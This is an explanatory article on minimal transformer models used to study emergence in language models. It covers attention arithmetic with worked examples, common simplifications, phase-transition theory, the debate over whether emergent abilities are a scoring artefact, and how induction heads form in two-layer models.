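# Minimal transformer models of emergence and their relevance to large language models

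## Attention models small enough to take apart

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. A minimal transformer model has only one or a few attention layers and is often simplified further, so that researchers can derive its behaviour mathematically or trace it weight by weight. They build such models largely to study emergence, the sudden appearance of an ability as a network trains for longer, sees more data or grows. Sudden changes in a large language model are easy to record but hard to explain, because billions of weights change together. Researchers may be able to explain such a change completely in a model simple enough that two equations describe its training.

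Elhage, Nanda and colleagues gave the approach much of its vocabulary in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). They studied attention-only transformers with at most two layers, whereas OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 96. They planned to find simple algorithmic patterns in the smallest models first, then look for the same patterns in larger ones.

### From tokens to a prediction

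A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers called its embedding. From then on it works only with these lists, or vectors, one for each position in the text. Every layer computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them, and the running total is the residual stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, layer $\ell$ performs two additions:

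$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1}+\mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}),\qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell+\mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Attn is the attention layer, the part of a transformer that moves information from one position to another. It runs several attention heads in parallel and adds their outputs. MLP is the feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function (the original transformer sets negative numbers to zero) and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Barez and colleagues draw a rough distinction in which attention routes and combines information, while feed-forward layers transform it and often supply stored facts.

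After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities that are positive and sum to one.

### One attention head by hand

An attention head uses softmax too, to set how much each token counts. At position $i$ the head computes

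$$\mathrm{head}(x)_i=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,W_O W_V x_j,\qquad A_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\le i}e^{s_{ik}}},\qquad s_{ij}=\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

The vector $W_Q x_i$ is the query of token $i$, and $W_K x_j$ is the key of token $j$. Their dot product, divided by the square root of their number of entries $d$, measures how relevant token $j$ is to token $i$. The value $W_V x_j$ is the content that token $j$ contributes, and $W_O$ maps the weighted sum of these values back into the residual stream. The sum stops at position $i$ because a model that predicts the next token may not use later ones. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) includes this restriction in its version of the equation.

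Suppose a text has three tokens, A, B and C, with embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and we want to compute the output at C. $W_Q$ has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and $W_K$ has rows (1, 0) and (0, −1). $W_V$ swaps the two entries of a vector, and $W_O$ is the identity. The query of C is then (2, 1). The keys of A, B and C are (1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, −1), so the dot products are 2, −1 and 1. Dividing these by √2 gives 1.41, −0.71 and 0.71. Their exponentials are 4.11, 0.49 and 2.03, which sum to 6.63, so the attention weights are 0.62, 0.07 and 0.31. The values are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and their weighted sum is (0.38, 0.93). Adding this to C's embedding gives (1.38, 1.93), the residual stream at C.

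Suppose the unembedding scores each token by the dot product of this vector with the token's embedding. A, B and C score 1.38, 1.93 and 3.31, which softmax converts to probabilities of 0.10, 0.18 and 0.72. The next-token prediction loss is the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability, so if the text continues with B, the loss is −ln 0.18, or 1.71. Without the head, B would have a probability of 0.21 and the loss would be 1.55, so these invented weights make the prediction worse.

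Training corrects such weights by gradient descent. For every weight, the training program works out how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write one step as

$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)}),$$

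where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss averaged over the training data, $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ for its slopes and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Nothing in this procedure is hidden, they point out, since researchers can record every weight and every slope. The difficulty lies in the number of weights and in the way each one's update depends on the others.

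A trained model can answer using associations stored in its weights, which is called in-weights learning. For example, Elhage and colleagues show that the direct path from embedding to unembedding, which skips attention, can store the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack". In-context learning means using information in the prompt to predict better, with no change to the weights. If a prompt pairs invented words with invented translations and then repeats one of the words, only in-context learning can supply the translation. Researchers measure in-context learning either by few-shot accuracy, the share of correct answers after a few worked examples in the prompt, or by how much lower the model's loss is on late tokens than on early ones. Many studies of minimal models use a measure similar to few-shot accuracy, the squared error on one final question after a number of examples.

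### What the usual simplifications remove

Even one full attention layer is hard to analyse, so theorists simplify it further. Some of these simplifications preserve what a head can compute but change how it trains, which matters for studying sudden changes during training.

Merging the query and key matrices is a change of this kind. Only the product $W_Q^\top W_K$ enters the scores, so one matrix can replace two. In the example, the merged matrix has rows (1, 0) and (1, −1) and gives the dot products 2, −1 and 1. The merged head is mathematically equivalent to the original but learns differently. *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) showed that, from small initial weights, a merged model learns in one abrupt drop of the loss, while a model with separate matrices learns in several drops separated by plateaus. Simulations with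 softmax showed the same contrast.

In *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026) trained one-layer softmax models to predict the next token. The models reached near-zero loss whether the matrices were merged or separate, but their attention patterns differed. Models with every matrix separate made many correct predictions while placing little attention on the informative tokens. *Spin glass model of in-context learning* (2024) is more reassuring about merging. It found similar training curves for the two versions of linear attention, though separate matrices generalised better when training examples were scarce. Merging seems safe for claims about what a head can compute, but doubtful for claims about when it learns and in how many steps.

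Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, go further and use a single matrix as both query and key, which makes the score between two tokens the same in both directions. They also fix the value matrix to the identity, which leaves vectors unchanged, so the head returns a weighted average of the token vectors without transforming them. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) gives some justification for this choice of value matrix. In its one-layer model of recall from a noisy prompt, the value matrix starts at zero and training turns it into the identity.

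But fixing the value matrix can remove the phenomenon under study, a stall in the loss followed by a drop. Zhang and colleagues train a value weight together with the merged query-key matrix. The prediction depends on the product of the two, so while both are near zero, both have small gradients and the loss stalls before it drops. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) combines linear attention with a value matrix fixed to the identity. The prediction is then linear in the remaining weights and the training loss is bowl-shaped. With very small steps, gradient descent lowers this loss fastest at the start, so the loss cannot stall and then drop.

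Removing the feed-forward layers takes away much of a transformer's capacity to store facts. Elhage and colleagues left them out partly because they had made little progress in understanding them, and they called the omission a major weakness of their work. Removing the layers also removes a competitor to attention. In the one-layer model of *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, the feed-forward weights learn a fixed association first, while attention is still spread almost evenly over the prompt.

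These models usually also omit layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size before a layer uses it. Elhage and colleagues argue that neighbouring weights can absorb it, up to a scale factor that varies with the input. This argument also concerns what the model computes. Removing normalisation can still make a task harder to solve, as Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) found with an otherwise standard small transformer in *The emergence of sparse attention*.

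Replacing softmax with linear attention is a more fundamental change, because it alters what a head can do. Linear attention uses the raw scores and leaves out the exponentials and the division by their total. The exponential is nearly linear around zero, where $e^s \approx 1+s$, so *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (Duranthon, Marion and colleagues, 2025) describes linear attention as softmax linearised around the origin. In the three-token example, dividing the scores by the number of tokens gives weights of 0.47, −0.24 and 0.24. One is negative, and they do not sum to one. If all the scores double, softmax raises the weight of A from 0.62 to 0.80 and leaves B with about 0.01. Linear attention doubles every weight and keeps the proportions the same, so larger scores do not make it more selective. Despite its name, linear attention is not linear in the prompt, because it multiplies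 three token vectors together, two in the score and one in the value.

How much is lost by replacing softmax attention with linear attention depends on the task. Duranthon and colleagues study a problem in which the answer depends on one token at a random position. With unlimited data, softmax attention can reach the lowest possible error, and they prove that linear attention cannot. But according to *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025), softmax attention approaches a normalised form of linear attention as prompts made of random Gaussian vectors grow longer. In the paper's experiments, the linear version did slightly better at finite lengths. Linear attention is therefore a reasonable substitute when a head has to average over many examples, but a poor one when it has to pick out a single token.

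Measurements on language models are consistent with this. Duranthon and colleagues reproduce results that Shen and colleagues published in 2024 for models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Methods related to linear attention matched softmax on tests of linguistic proficiency but did worse at retrieving a fact from a long text. Ahn, Yun and colleagues (2023) defend the simplification on other grounds in *Linear attention is (maybe) all you need (to understand transformer optimization)*. Their shallow linear transformers reproduced several prominent features of how transformers train. The simplification may not preserve abruptness, though. On a copying task, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Phase Transitions in Attention* that the correct attention pattern appears abruptly under softmax and gradually under linear attention.

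Theorists also simplify the data. They replace text, which has grammar, topics and rare words, with data that contain only the structure the researcher puts there. Some use vectors drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution. Others use one-hot vectors, which have a single one among zeros, so any two different tokens are equally dissimilar. Cui and colleagues draw each token independently of its neighbours, and note that correlated tokens are possible but make the formulae much more complicated.

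Many minimal models also train on a supervised task with one prescribed answer instead of next-token prediction. The most common such task is in-context linear regression. Each prompt lists several pairs of $x$ and $y = w\cdot x$, where $w$ is a hidden vector, and ends with an $x$ whose $y$ the model must predict. Because $w$ is new for every prompt, the model cannot store it in its weights. Lavie and colleagues use a simpler task, in which the model must output the preceding token at each position. This is one half of an induction head, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts what followed it. They acknowledge that induction heads arise in practice from next-token prediction and say they chose the supervised task to keep the calculation tractable. Supervision removes the competition among the many things that next-token prediction rewards at once, but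 it leaves open whether a model would acquire the ability without being trained for it directly.

### Solving, simulating and inspecting

With enough of these simplifications, researchers can solve the equations of training exactly. As the steps of gradient descent become very small, training turns into a smooth motion called gradient flow, which a differential equation describes. Bai and Huang collect all the trainable weights that matter into one vector $\sigma$ and obtain

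$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt}=-A\sigma+b,\qquad \sigma(t)=e^{-At}\sigma(0)+A^{-1}\left(I-e^{-At}\right)b,$$

where the training prompts and their answers determine the matrix $A$ and the vector $b$, apart from a constant in $A$ that penalises large weights. For any given set of prompts, the formula yields the training error and the test error at every moment without a training run.

A second use of small models is to reduce training to a few equations that a computer can solve. In the model of Zucchet and colleagues, the answer depends only on the last token of the sequence, and the attention scores are free parameters that don't depend on the tokens' content. Under the symmetry assumptions of their analysis, two quantities describe all of training: how closely the output weights align with the correct ones, and how far the last token's score exceeds the others. Rysmakhanov, Letey and colleagues (2026),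 in *In-context classification*, also derive and numerically solve equations for a few summary numbers, but these describe the end of training. Their predictions closely match fully trained linear attention but only qualitatively resemble the behavior of standard softmax attention.

Other researchers train a small network normally and then inspect its weights. In a one-layer, attention-only transformer, Elhage and colleagues multiply each head's weight matrices to get two tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. One table gives the attention score for each pair of tokens, and the other gives the effect of attending to a token on the probability of every possible next token. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) applies such tables to completing a sentence like "Mary and John went out, and John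 gave a drink to" with the right name. Inspection examines a network that was actually trained, on a task closer to language than those solved exactly, but training again from different initial weights may produce a different solution. An exact solution avoids this uncertainty within its assumptions, but those assumptions describe a model that nobody would deploy.

### What an idealised model keeps

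Physicists have long worked with models that are false in detail. Simon and colleagues cite the harmonic oscillator, the hydrogen atom and the Ising model as cases that physicists can solve and learn from, and they see counterparts in simplified neural networks. The Ising model reduces a magnet to a grid of arrows that point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. It leaves out the chemistry of iron, but the interaction between neighbours is enough to produce a sharp onset of magnetisation. Cui and colleagues take it as the precedent for their model of attention. In both models, the change is strictly sharp only in the limit of infinite size, though such theories usually match simulations of moderate size closely. What to leave out depends on the question. Simon and colleagues observe that a map at the full resolution of the world would be as large as the world, and they ask theorists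 to state where a theory stops applying.

A result from a minimal model is therefore a hypothesis about large language models, and only measurements on large models can confirm it. The mechanism, the abruptness of the change and the numerical values may each carry over without the others. Zucchet and colleagues compared their two-equation model with a transformer of two layers and four heads, which is still far smaller than a language model. Both showed a plateau followed by a sharp drop, and longer sequences delayed the drop in both. But the length of the plateau grew with the 0.49th power of the token dimension in the simple model and with the 1.29th power in the transformer, so doubling the dimension makes the plateau about 1.4 times as long in the simple model and 2.4 times as long in the transformer. Simon and colleagues predict that transfer will also fail in the opposite direction,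 with a theory that fits realistic networks breaking down in many small and handcrafted ones.

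## What counts as an abrupt change

Researchers study sudden changes in four ways. They follow a single model through training, train separate models on different amounts of data, compare models of different sizes, or fix a model's weights and follow its output through one generated text. Each of these can produce a curve that stays flat and then rises sharply. Researchers use the word "emergence" for all four, but a result about one does not carry over to another.

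Training time and amount of data are easy to confuse, because a model that trains for longer is often trained on more text as well. The copying model of Lavie and colleagues separates the two. Each point on their curves is a different network, trained to the end on a fixed number of examples. Their theory predicts which attention pattern the data favour most, whether or not gradient descent finds it. A threshold in the number of examples can't be used to predict the training step at which the pattern will appear.

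A jump in scores between small and large models can also appear because training stopped before the small models had learned the task. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a family of open language models from 2023, at sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. On average, larger models learned tasks such as repeating a sequence at earlier training steps. For example, a large model might learn a task at step 40,000 while a small one would need 200,000 steps. Pythia's training stops at step 143,000, so a plot of final scores against size would show a jump, even though the small model would have learned the task with more training.

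When the weights are fixed and only the position in the text changes, a switch in the model's output, called a tipping point, has to come from what the model has already written.

### Phase transitions in the strict sense

Many authors call these jumps phase transitions, a term with an exact meaning in physics. An order parameter $m$ is a single number that summarises the state of a system, such as the overlap between a head's attention and the correct pattern. A control parameter is the quantity that the researcher varies. In the introduction to the subject that Lavie and colleagues append to their paper, the probability of each state is

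$$p(m)\propto e^{-\Lambda s(m)}.$$

Here $s$ is an energy function and $\Lambda$ is a number that grows with the size of the system. States with low energy are likely. In a learning problem, a pattern has low energy if it predicts the training data well without needing large weights. As $\Lambda$ grows, the probability gathers around the lowest point of $s$, with a spread proportional to $1/\sqrt{\Lambda}$. A phase transition is a value of the control parameter at which the system's behaviour changes non-smoothly in the limit of infinite $\Lambda$.

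Three polynomials like those Lavie and colleagues use, with simple numerical coefficients, show the possible cases. The control parameter $r$ falls as the amount of data grows.

$$\text{second-order:}\quad s(m)=\tfrac{r}{2}m^2+\tfrac14 m^4$$

$$\text{first-order:}\quad s(m)=\tfrac{r}{2}m^2-m^4+\tfrac12 m^6$$

$$\text{crossover:}\quad s(m)=-0.01\,m+\tfrac{r}{2}m^2+\tfrac14 m^4$$

In the second-order case, the lowest point is at $m=0$ when $r$ is positive. When $r$ is negative, it is at $m=\pm\sqrt{-r}$, so $|m|$ is 0.1 at $r=-0.01$ and 0.2 at $r=-0.04$. The order parameter grows from zero without a jump, but its graph has a corner at $r=0$.

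In the first-order case, the energy at $r=1$ is $\tfrac12 m^2(1-m^2)^2$, which is zero at $m=0$ and $m=\pm1$. The lowest point is at $m=0$ for larger $r$ and at or beyond $\pm1$ for smaller $r$. As $r$ decreases through 1, the order parameter therefore jumps from 0 to 1 without taking any value in between.

The crossover adds a slight tilt to the second-order energy. Its lowest point moves from 0.02 at $r=0.5$ through 0.22 at $r=0$ to 0.72 at $r=-0.5$. The change is fast, but the curve has no corner or break, even in the infinite limit.

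A finite system cannot show the corner or the break either, because its average state is a ratio of two integrals that vary smoothly with $r$. In the first-order example, the state $m=1$ is $e^{\Lambda(1-r)/2}$ times as probable as $m=0$. As $r$ falls from 1.02 to 0.98 with $\Lambda=100$, this ratio rises from 0.37 to 2.7, so both states remain common throughout. With $\Lambda=1000$, it rises from about 1 in 22,000 to 22,000 to 1. The average over many such systems follows a smooth curve in both cases, but the change happens over a ten times narrower range of $r$ when $\Lambda$ is ten times larger. In the crossover, the width stays roughly the same however large $\Lambda$ becomes. A single steep curve could come from either a transition or a crossover, so physicists tell them apart by repeating the measurement at several system sizes, a method called finite-size scaling.

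Researchers can rarely apply this test to real language models. Cui and colleagues take the token dimension and the number of training examples to infinity together, at a fixed ratio. They note that the trained models studied in interpretability research have no such tractable limit.

The type of transition also affects whether there is advance warning. Near a second-order transition, the bottom of the energy curve flattens and the order parameter fluctuates increasingly, which can be measured. A first-order transition may come without this warning. In the example, $m=0$ remains a local minimum until $r$ reaches zero, well past the threshold at $r=1$. A training run that starts at $m=0$ may stay stuck behind the energy barrier after a better solution exists, so the observed jump may come later than the theory's threshold.

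### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scores

The best-known claims of abrupt change concern model size and use a much looser definition. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until 68 billion. Wei and colleagues described such patterns as phase transitions, which they defined as dramatic changes that no one would have foreseen from smaller systems, without requiring an order parameter or an infinite limit.

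The definition also does not set a single scale at which each ability must appear. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion scored near chance, while Google's PaLM did better with 62 billion. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and a different architecture as possible reasons. They plotted most scores against training compute and found similar curves when they used parameters instead, because most model families had increased the two roughly in proportion. They did not plot scores against the amount of data, since in many families, models of every size were trained on the same number of examples.

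In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from how tests score answers. They took emergence to mean a change with model size that is both sharp and unpredictable, a stricter definition than the one from 2022. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right independently with probability $p$, its exact-match score is $p^{10}$.

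| Accuracy per token | Exact-match score | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

If an answer has ten tokens and errors are independent, raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the exact-match score by less than three percentage points, while the same increase from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 32 points. Steady progress on tokens can therefore look like a sudden jump after a long period near zero. Small test sets exaggerate the effect. A model with a true exact-match score of 0.001 has about a 91 per cent chance of getting nothing right on 100 questions, so it appears to lack the ability.

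Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved gradually instead of jumping. When they added test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also found that over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities others had reported on BIG-Bench appeared under two metrics. These were exact match and a multiple-choice metric that gives full marks if the correct option has the highest probability and nothing otherwise.

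The second metric matters because Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation and found it incomplete. They had shown that on six BIG-Bench tasks the loss improved among small models whose task scores were flat. But they objected that abilities also emerge on classification tasks, which don't require a model to get every part of a long answer right. Schaeffer and colleagues could reply that multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold. If the probability of the correct option out of two rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the score for that question goes from 0 to 1. On tasks where LaMDA's performance seemed to jump, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities.

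The argument explains how a smooth improvement can look abrupt, but it assumes that the improvement is smooth. Schaeffer and colleagues derive their example from the steady fall of the loss with model size, but the loss is an average over all text and can hide jumps on particular tokens. Their GPT-3 evidence comes from four models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest two differ in size by a factor of 26, and so few widely spaced points cannot rule out a steep rise between them. The argument also treats token errors as independent, which they acknowledge is an approximation. For example, if a model is equally likely to get every token right or every token wrong, its token accuracy and exact-match score are both 0.5, however long the answer is.

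The all-or-nothing score may also be the one that matters in practice. A sum with nine correct digits out of ten is still wrong, and a user who needs the whole answer will notice little progress until late. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best metric may depend on human preferences. They also say that large language models may have emergent abilities, and that their criticism applies to some earlier claims.

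### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Part of the disagreement is now about how to define emergence. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) ask whether an ability still counts as emergent if it jumps under a binary metric but rises continuously under a finer one. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on what it means for a small model to lack an ability, since a model with a true score of 0.001 does not quite lack it.

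Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose defining emergence without reference to scale. They call a system's behaviour emergent only if its parts jointly carry information about the outcome that no part carries alone. For example, if an outcome is 1 exactly when two random bits differ, the two bits together determine it, though neither alone helps predict it. This criterion does not depend on a test's scoring rule, but it does not test for abruptness either, because a network could acquire such joint information gradually. Applying it also requires choosing a formula for the information that the parts share. Riedl and Rosas report that some of the principles behind the competing formulas are incompatible and that no formula is best for every purpose.

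Newer experiments have looked for jumps that still appear with a continuous measure. Baherwani and colleagues tracked the probability that Pythia models gave to one correct next token, so errors could not compound over a long answer. The probability stayed very small and then rose abruptly between two neighbouring checkpoints, usually 1,000 steps apart. Probability is a nonlinear function of the model's scores, so some steepening is automatic. But if the log-odds of the correct token rose steadily from −10 to 10 over the whole run, the probability would take almost half of training to rise from 1 to 99 per cent.

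They also found a change inside the models, which the scoring argument cannot explain. When they copied attention patterns from the checkpoint after the jump into the checkpoint before it, the earlier checkpoint gained most of the improvement. However, this evidence is about jumps during training, in models far smaller than those in the 2022 survey, so it does not show that the reported jumps with model size were real. On that question, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found that training runs at the same model size can split into a successful and a failing cluster, even when loss is the measure.

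The choice of score therefore explains many of the published jumps with model size, but not every abrupt change in a language model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends that, before claiming emergence, researchers replace exact match with a continuous score, separate easy questions from hard ones, vary the prompts, remove worked examples from them, and look for internal quantities that change before the visible jump. Evidence for the strongest claims would also include an intervention on the mechanism, as in the Pythia experiment.

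### A change that the loss does not show

One continuous measure can change abruptly while another changes smoothly. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained an eight-layer model with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare one character at a time. They used five seeds, trained for up to 600 epochs, and regularly sampled 30,000 characters of output. The training and validation losses changed smoothly, but the generated text changed markedly around epochs 230 to 250. The average length of correct words, meaning words that occur in the training text, rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of incorrect words peaked and then collapsed.

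Hong and Hong's main evidence is a statistic, $D$. They cut the output into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each and divided the variance of these counts by their mean. $D$ is 1 for a Poisson distribution, which describes rare and independent events. For correct words, $D$ started near 1 and ended below it, while for incorrect words it started below 1 and rose towards it. Hong and Hong interpret the low values for correct words as regular, structured usage.

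A simpler explanation for the same reversal would be that each word is correct with probability $q$, independently of its neighbours. The number of correct words in a window then has mean $21q$ and variance $21q(1-q)$, so $D=1-q$ for correct words and $D=q$ for incorrect ones. If $q$ rises from 0.1 to 0.9, $D$ falls from 0.9 to 0.1 for correct words and rises from 0.1 to 0.9 for incorrect ones, without any order in the sequence of words. Hong and Hong also measured how far the whole distribution of counts lies from a Poisson distribution, but under the same assumption this distance also depends only on $q$, so it adds little independent support. The simpler explanation does not account for why the share of correct words would change so quickly.

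Hong and Hong argue that their measures are continuous and so avoid the criticism by Schaeffer and colleagues, but they count a word as correct only if every character is right, which is exact match on a small scale. By default, they also generated text by taking the most probable character at each step, so a tiny change in probability could change one character and everything after it. The peak in the number of different incorrect words is also consistent with a gradual change. A model makes few different errors both when it repeats a few fragments and when it spells almost everything correctly, so the variety is greatest somewhere in between.

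Hong and Hong's result is not a phase transition in the strict sense. Their control variable is training time, and they trained one size of model on one dataset, so the experiment does not approach an infinite limit. They interpret the temporary rise in errors as the crossing of a barrier, which would suggest a first-order transition, but they leave finite-size scaling and classifying the transition to future work. The smooth loss does not rule out an abrupt change, since it averages over all characters and could hide a jump in a few of them. A more direct test would be to track the probability of "u" after "yo" through training. The word "you" became common in the same period, and if this probability rose gradually throughout, the sudden change would come from how they generated and counted words.

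## The induction head in two-layer models

The formation of induction heads is one abrupt change that researchers have traced from the loss curve down to individual weight matrices. It happens early in the training of language models and, unlike the change that Hong and Hong reported, is visible in the loss. Elhage and colleagues discovered these heads in 2021 while analyzing a two-layer, attention-only transformer. If token B followed token A earlier in a text and A appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B. The rule does not depend on which tokens A and B are, so it also works for pairs that never occurred together in the training data.

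### The circuit step by step

The circuit consists of two heads in different layers. Suppose the model reads a start marker followed by A, B, C and A, and has to predict the next token. To show that two layers are enough for such a task, *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2024) divides each vector in the residual stream into three blocks of entries. One block holds the token at that position, and the other two are for the token before it and the prediction.

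In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity into the second block. The vector at B's position then contains B in its first block and A in its second.

In the second layer, the induction head computes its query from the first block and its keys from the second. The current token is A, so its query matches only the key at B's position, the one place where the preceding token was A. The head then copies the token at that position, B, into the prediction block. If a match scores 5 and everything else scores 0, softmax gives these attention weights:

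| Position | Token | Preceding token, from layer 1 | Score for the query A | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start marker | start marker | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | A | start marker | 0 | 0.007 |
| 3 | B | A | 5 | 0.974 |
| 4 | C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| 5 | A | C | 0 | 0.007 |

The first position has no predecessor, so the head can only attend to the marker itself.

Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition, because the output of the first head enters the second through its keys. In the notation for a single head, the part of the score that matters is

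$$s_{ij}\approx\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K W'_O W'_V\,x_{j-1})}{\sqrt d},$$

where the primed matrices belong to the previous-token head. The score for position $j$ depends on the token at position $j-1$.

Other circuits can produce the same behaviour. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, report signs of a second version in OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019). There, the first head retrieves the position of an earlier copy of the current token, and the second head attends to the next position. Weights are much harder to analyse in large models with feed-forward layers, so Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by what it does on a repeated sequence of random tokens. It must attend to the token that followed the earlier copy and raise that token's score.

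Elhage and colleagues had used the same kind of test. They repeated a random sequence three times, so knowledge of language could not help, and the heads still attended to the right tokens. They also multiplied out the weights to check whether the heads match each token with itself and raise the probability of the token they attend to. A matrix that mostly maps tokens to themselves tends to have positive eigenvalues, and the induction heads had strongly positive ones for both matching and copying. Elhage and colleagues treat this as strong evidence but not proof, because a matrix with positive eigenvalues can still lower the scores of some tokens.

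In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured how much of a trained circuit this description captures. In two-layer models, he replaced each head's attention with an idealised pattern and measured how much of the head's reduction in loss remained. For the previous-token head, perfect attention to the previous token preserved 99 per cent of the reduction. For the induction head, the simple matching rule preserved about 65 per cent, and matching on two preceding tokens raised this to about 75 per cent. Even in a two-layer model, about a quarter of the induction head's benefit came from behaviour that neither rule describes.

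### Why one ordinary layer is not enough

In a model with a single ordinary attention layer, the attention score between two positions depends only on their tokens and positions. In the text "A B C D A", the key for B therefore contains nothing about the A before it. Without information about position, the model must make the same prediction after "A B C D A" as after "A D C B A", because both texts contain the same tokens and end in A. To repeat the earlier pattern, it would have to predict B after the first text and D after the second.

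Positional information can separate these two texts, but it does not solve the general problem. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove this in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, using sequences such as 0 1 0 0 ? 1 0 0 ?, in which every second symbol is an arbitrary bit. The model must output the bit that followed the earlier question mark. A head's output is a ratio of sums over positions, so a few numbers summarise everything the arbitrary bits contribute, and these numbers do not depend on where the earlier question mark is. Since the question mark could come before any of the bits, the numbers must contain enough information to recover all of them.

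The capacity of the summary is proportional to $hmp$, the number of heads times the embedding dimension times the bits of precision. This product must therefore grow at least in proportion to the sequence length $n$. A two-layer transformer can solve the task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed embedding dimension and precision that grows only as $\log n$.

The proof leaves an exception for very wide models. A layer with a separate vector entry for every position could pass on the whole sequence and leave the search to the output function, which Sanford and colleagues allow to be arbitrarily complicated. The bound also does not rule out an induction circuit in a one-layer model the size of Olsson and colleagues' small models, which had 12 heads per layer and a dimension of 768. At 16 bits, the product is about 147,000, well above their context length of 8,192 tokens. No such circuit formed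 in the experiments, probably because the simple layers after attention could not extract the answer from such a summary of the sequence.

One-layer models use a cruder kind of copying. Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model raised the probability of tokens they attended to. These heads attend to earlier tokens that could plausibly follow the current one, according to statistics stored in the weights. This causes systematic errors. A head that learns to complete "keep ... in" with "mind" and "keep ... at" with "bay" also raises the probability of "keep ... in bay", because it computes where to attend separately from what to predict.

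### The jump in language-model training

Olsson and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, followed 34 transformers through training on text. The small ones had one to six layers, with or without feed-forward layers, and were trained on about 10 billion tokens. The larger ones had 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of the context than at the 50th, rather than by few-shot accuracy.

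In every model with more than one layer, the difference in loss between positions 50 and 500 rose suddenly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the correct token a probability about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads appeared during the same period of training. Olsson and colleagues place this period at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, although their details for the small models give 1 to 3 billion. For the large models, this was perhaps 1 to 2 per cent of the way through training.

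The loss curve also has a bump in this window, a short stretch in which the loss falls more steeply than before or after. Most new abilities would change the average loss too little to notice, so a bump suggests a widespread change. One-layer models showed neither the bump nor the sudden improvement in in-context learning.

Individual predictions changed as the mechanism implies. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing "The Dursleys", a name that had already occurred. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A general improvement in language modelling would not explain this decline.

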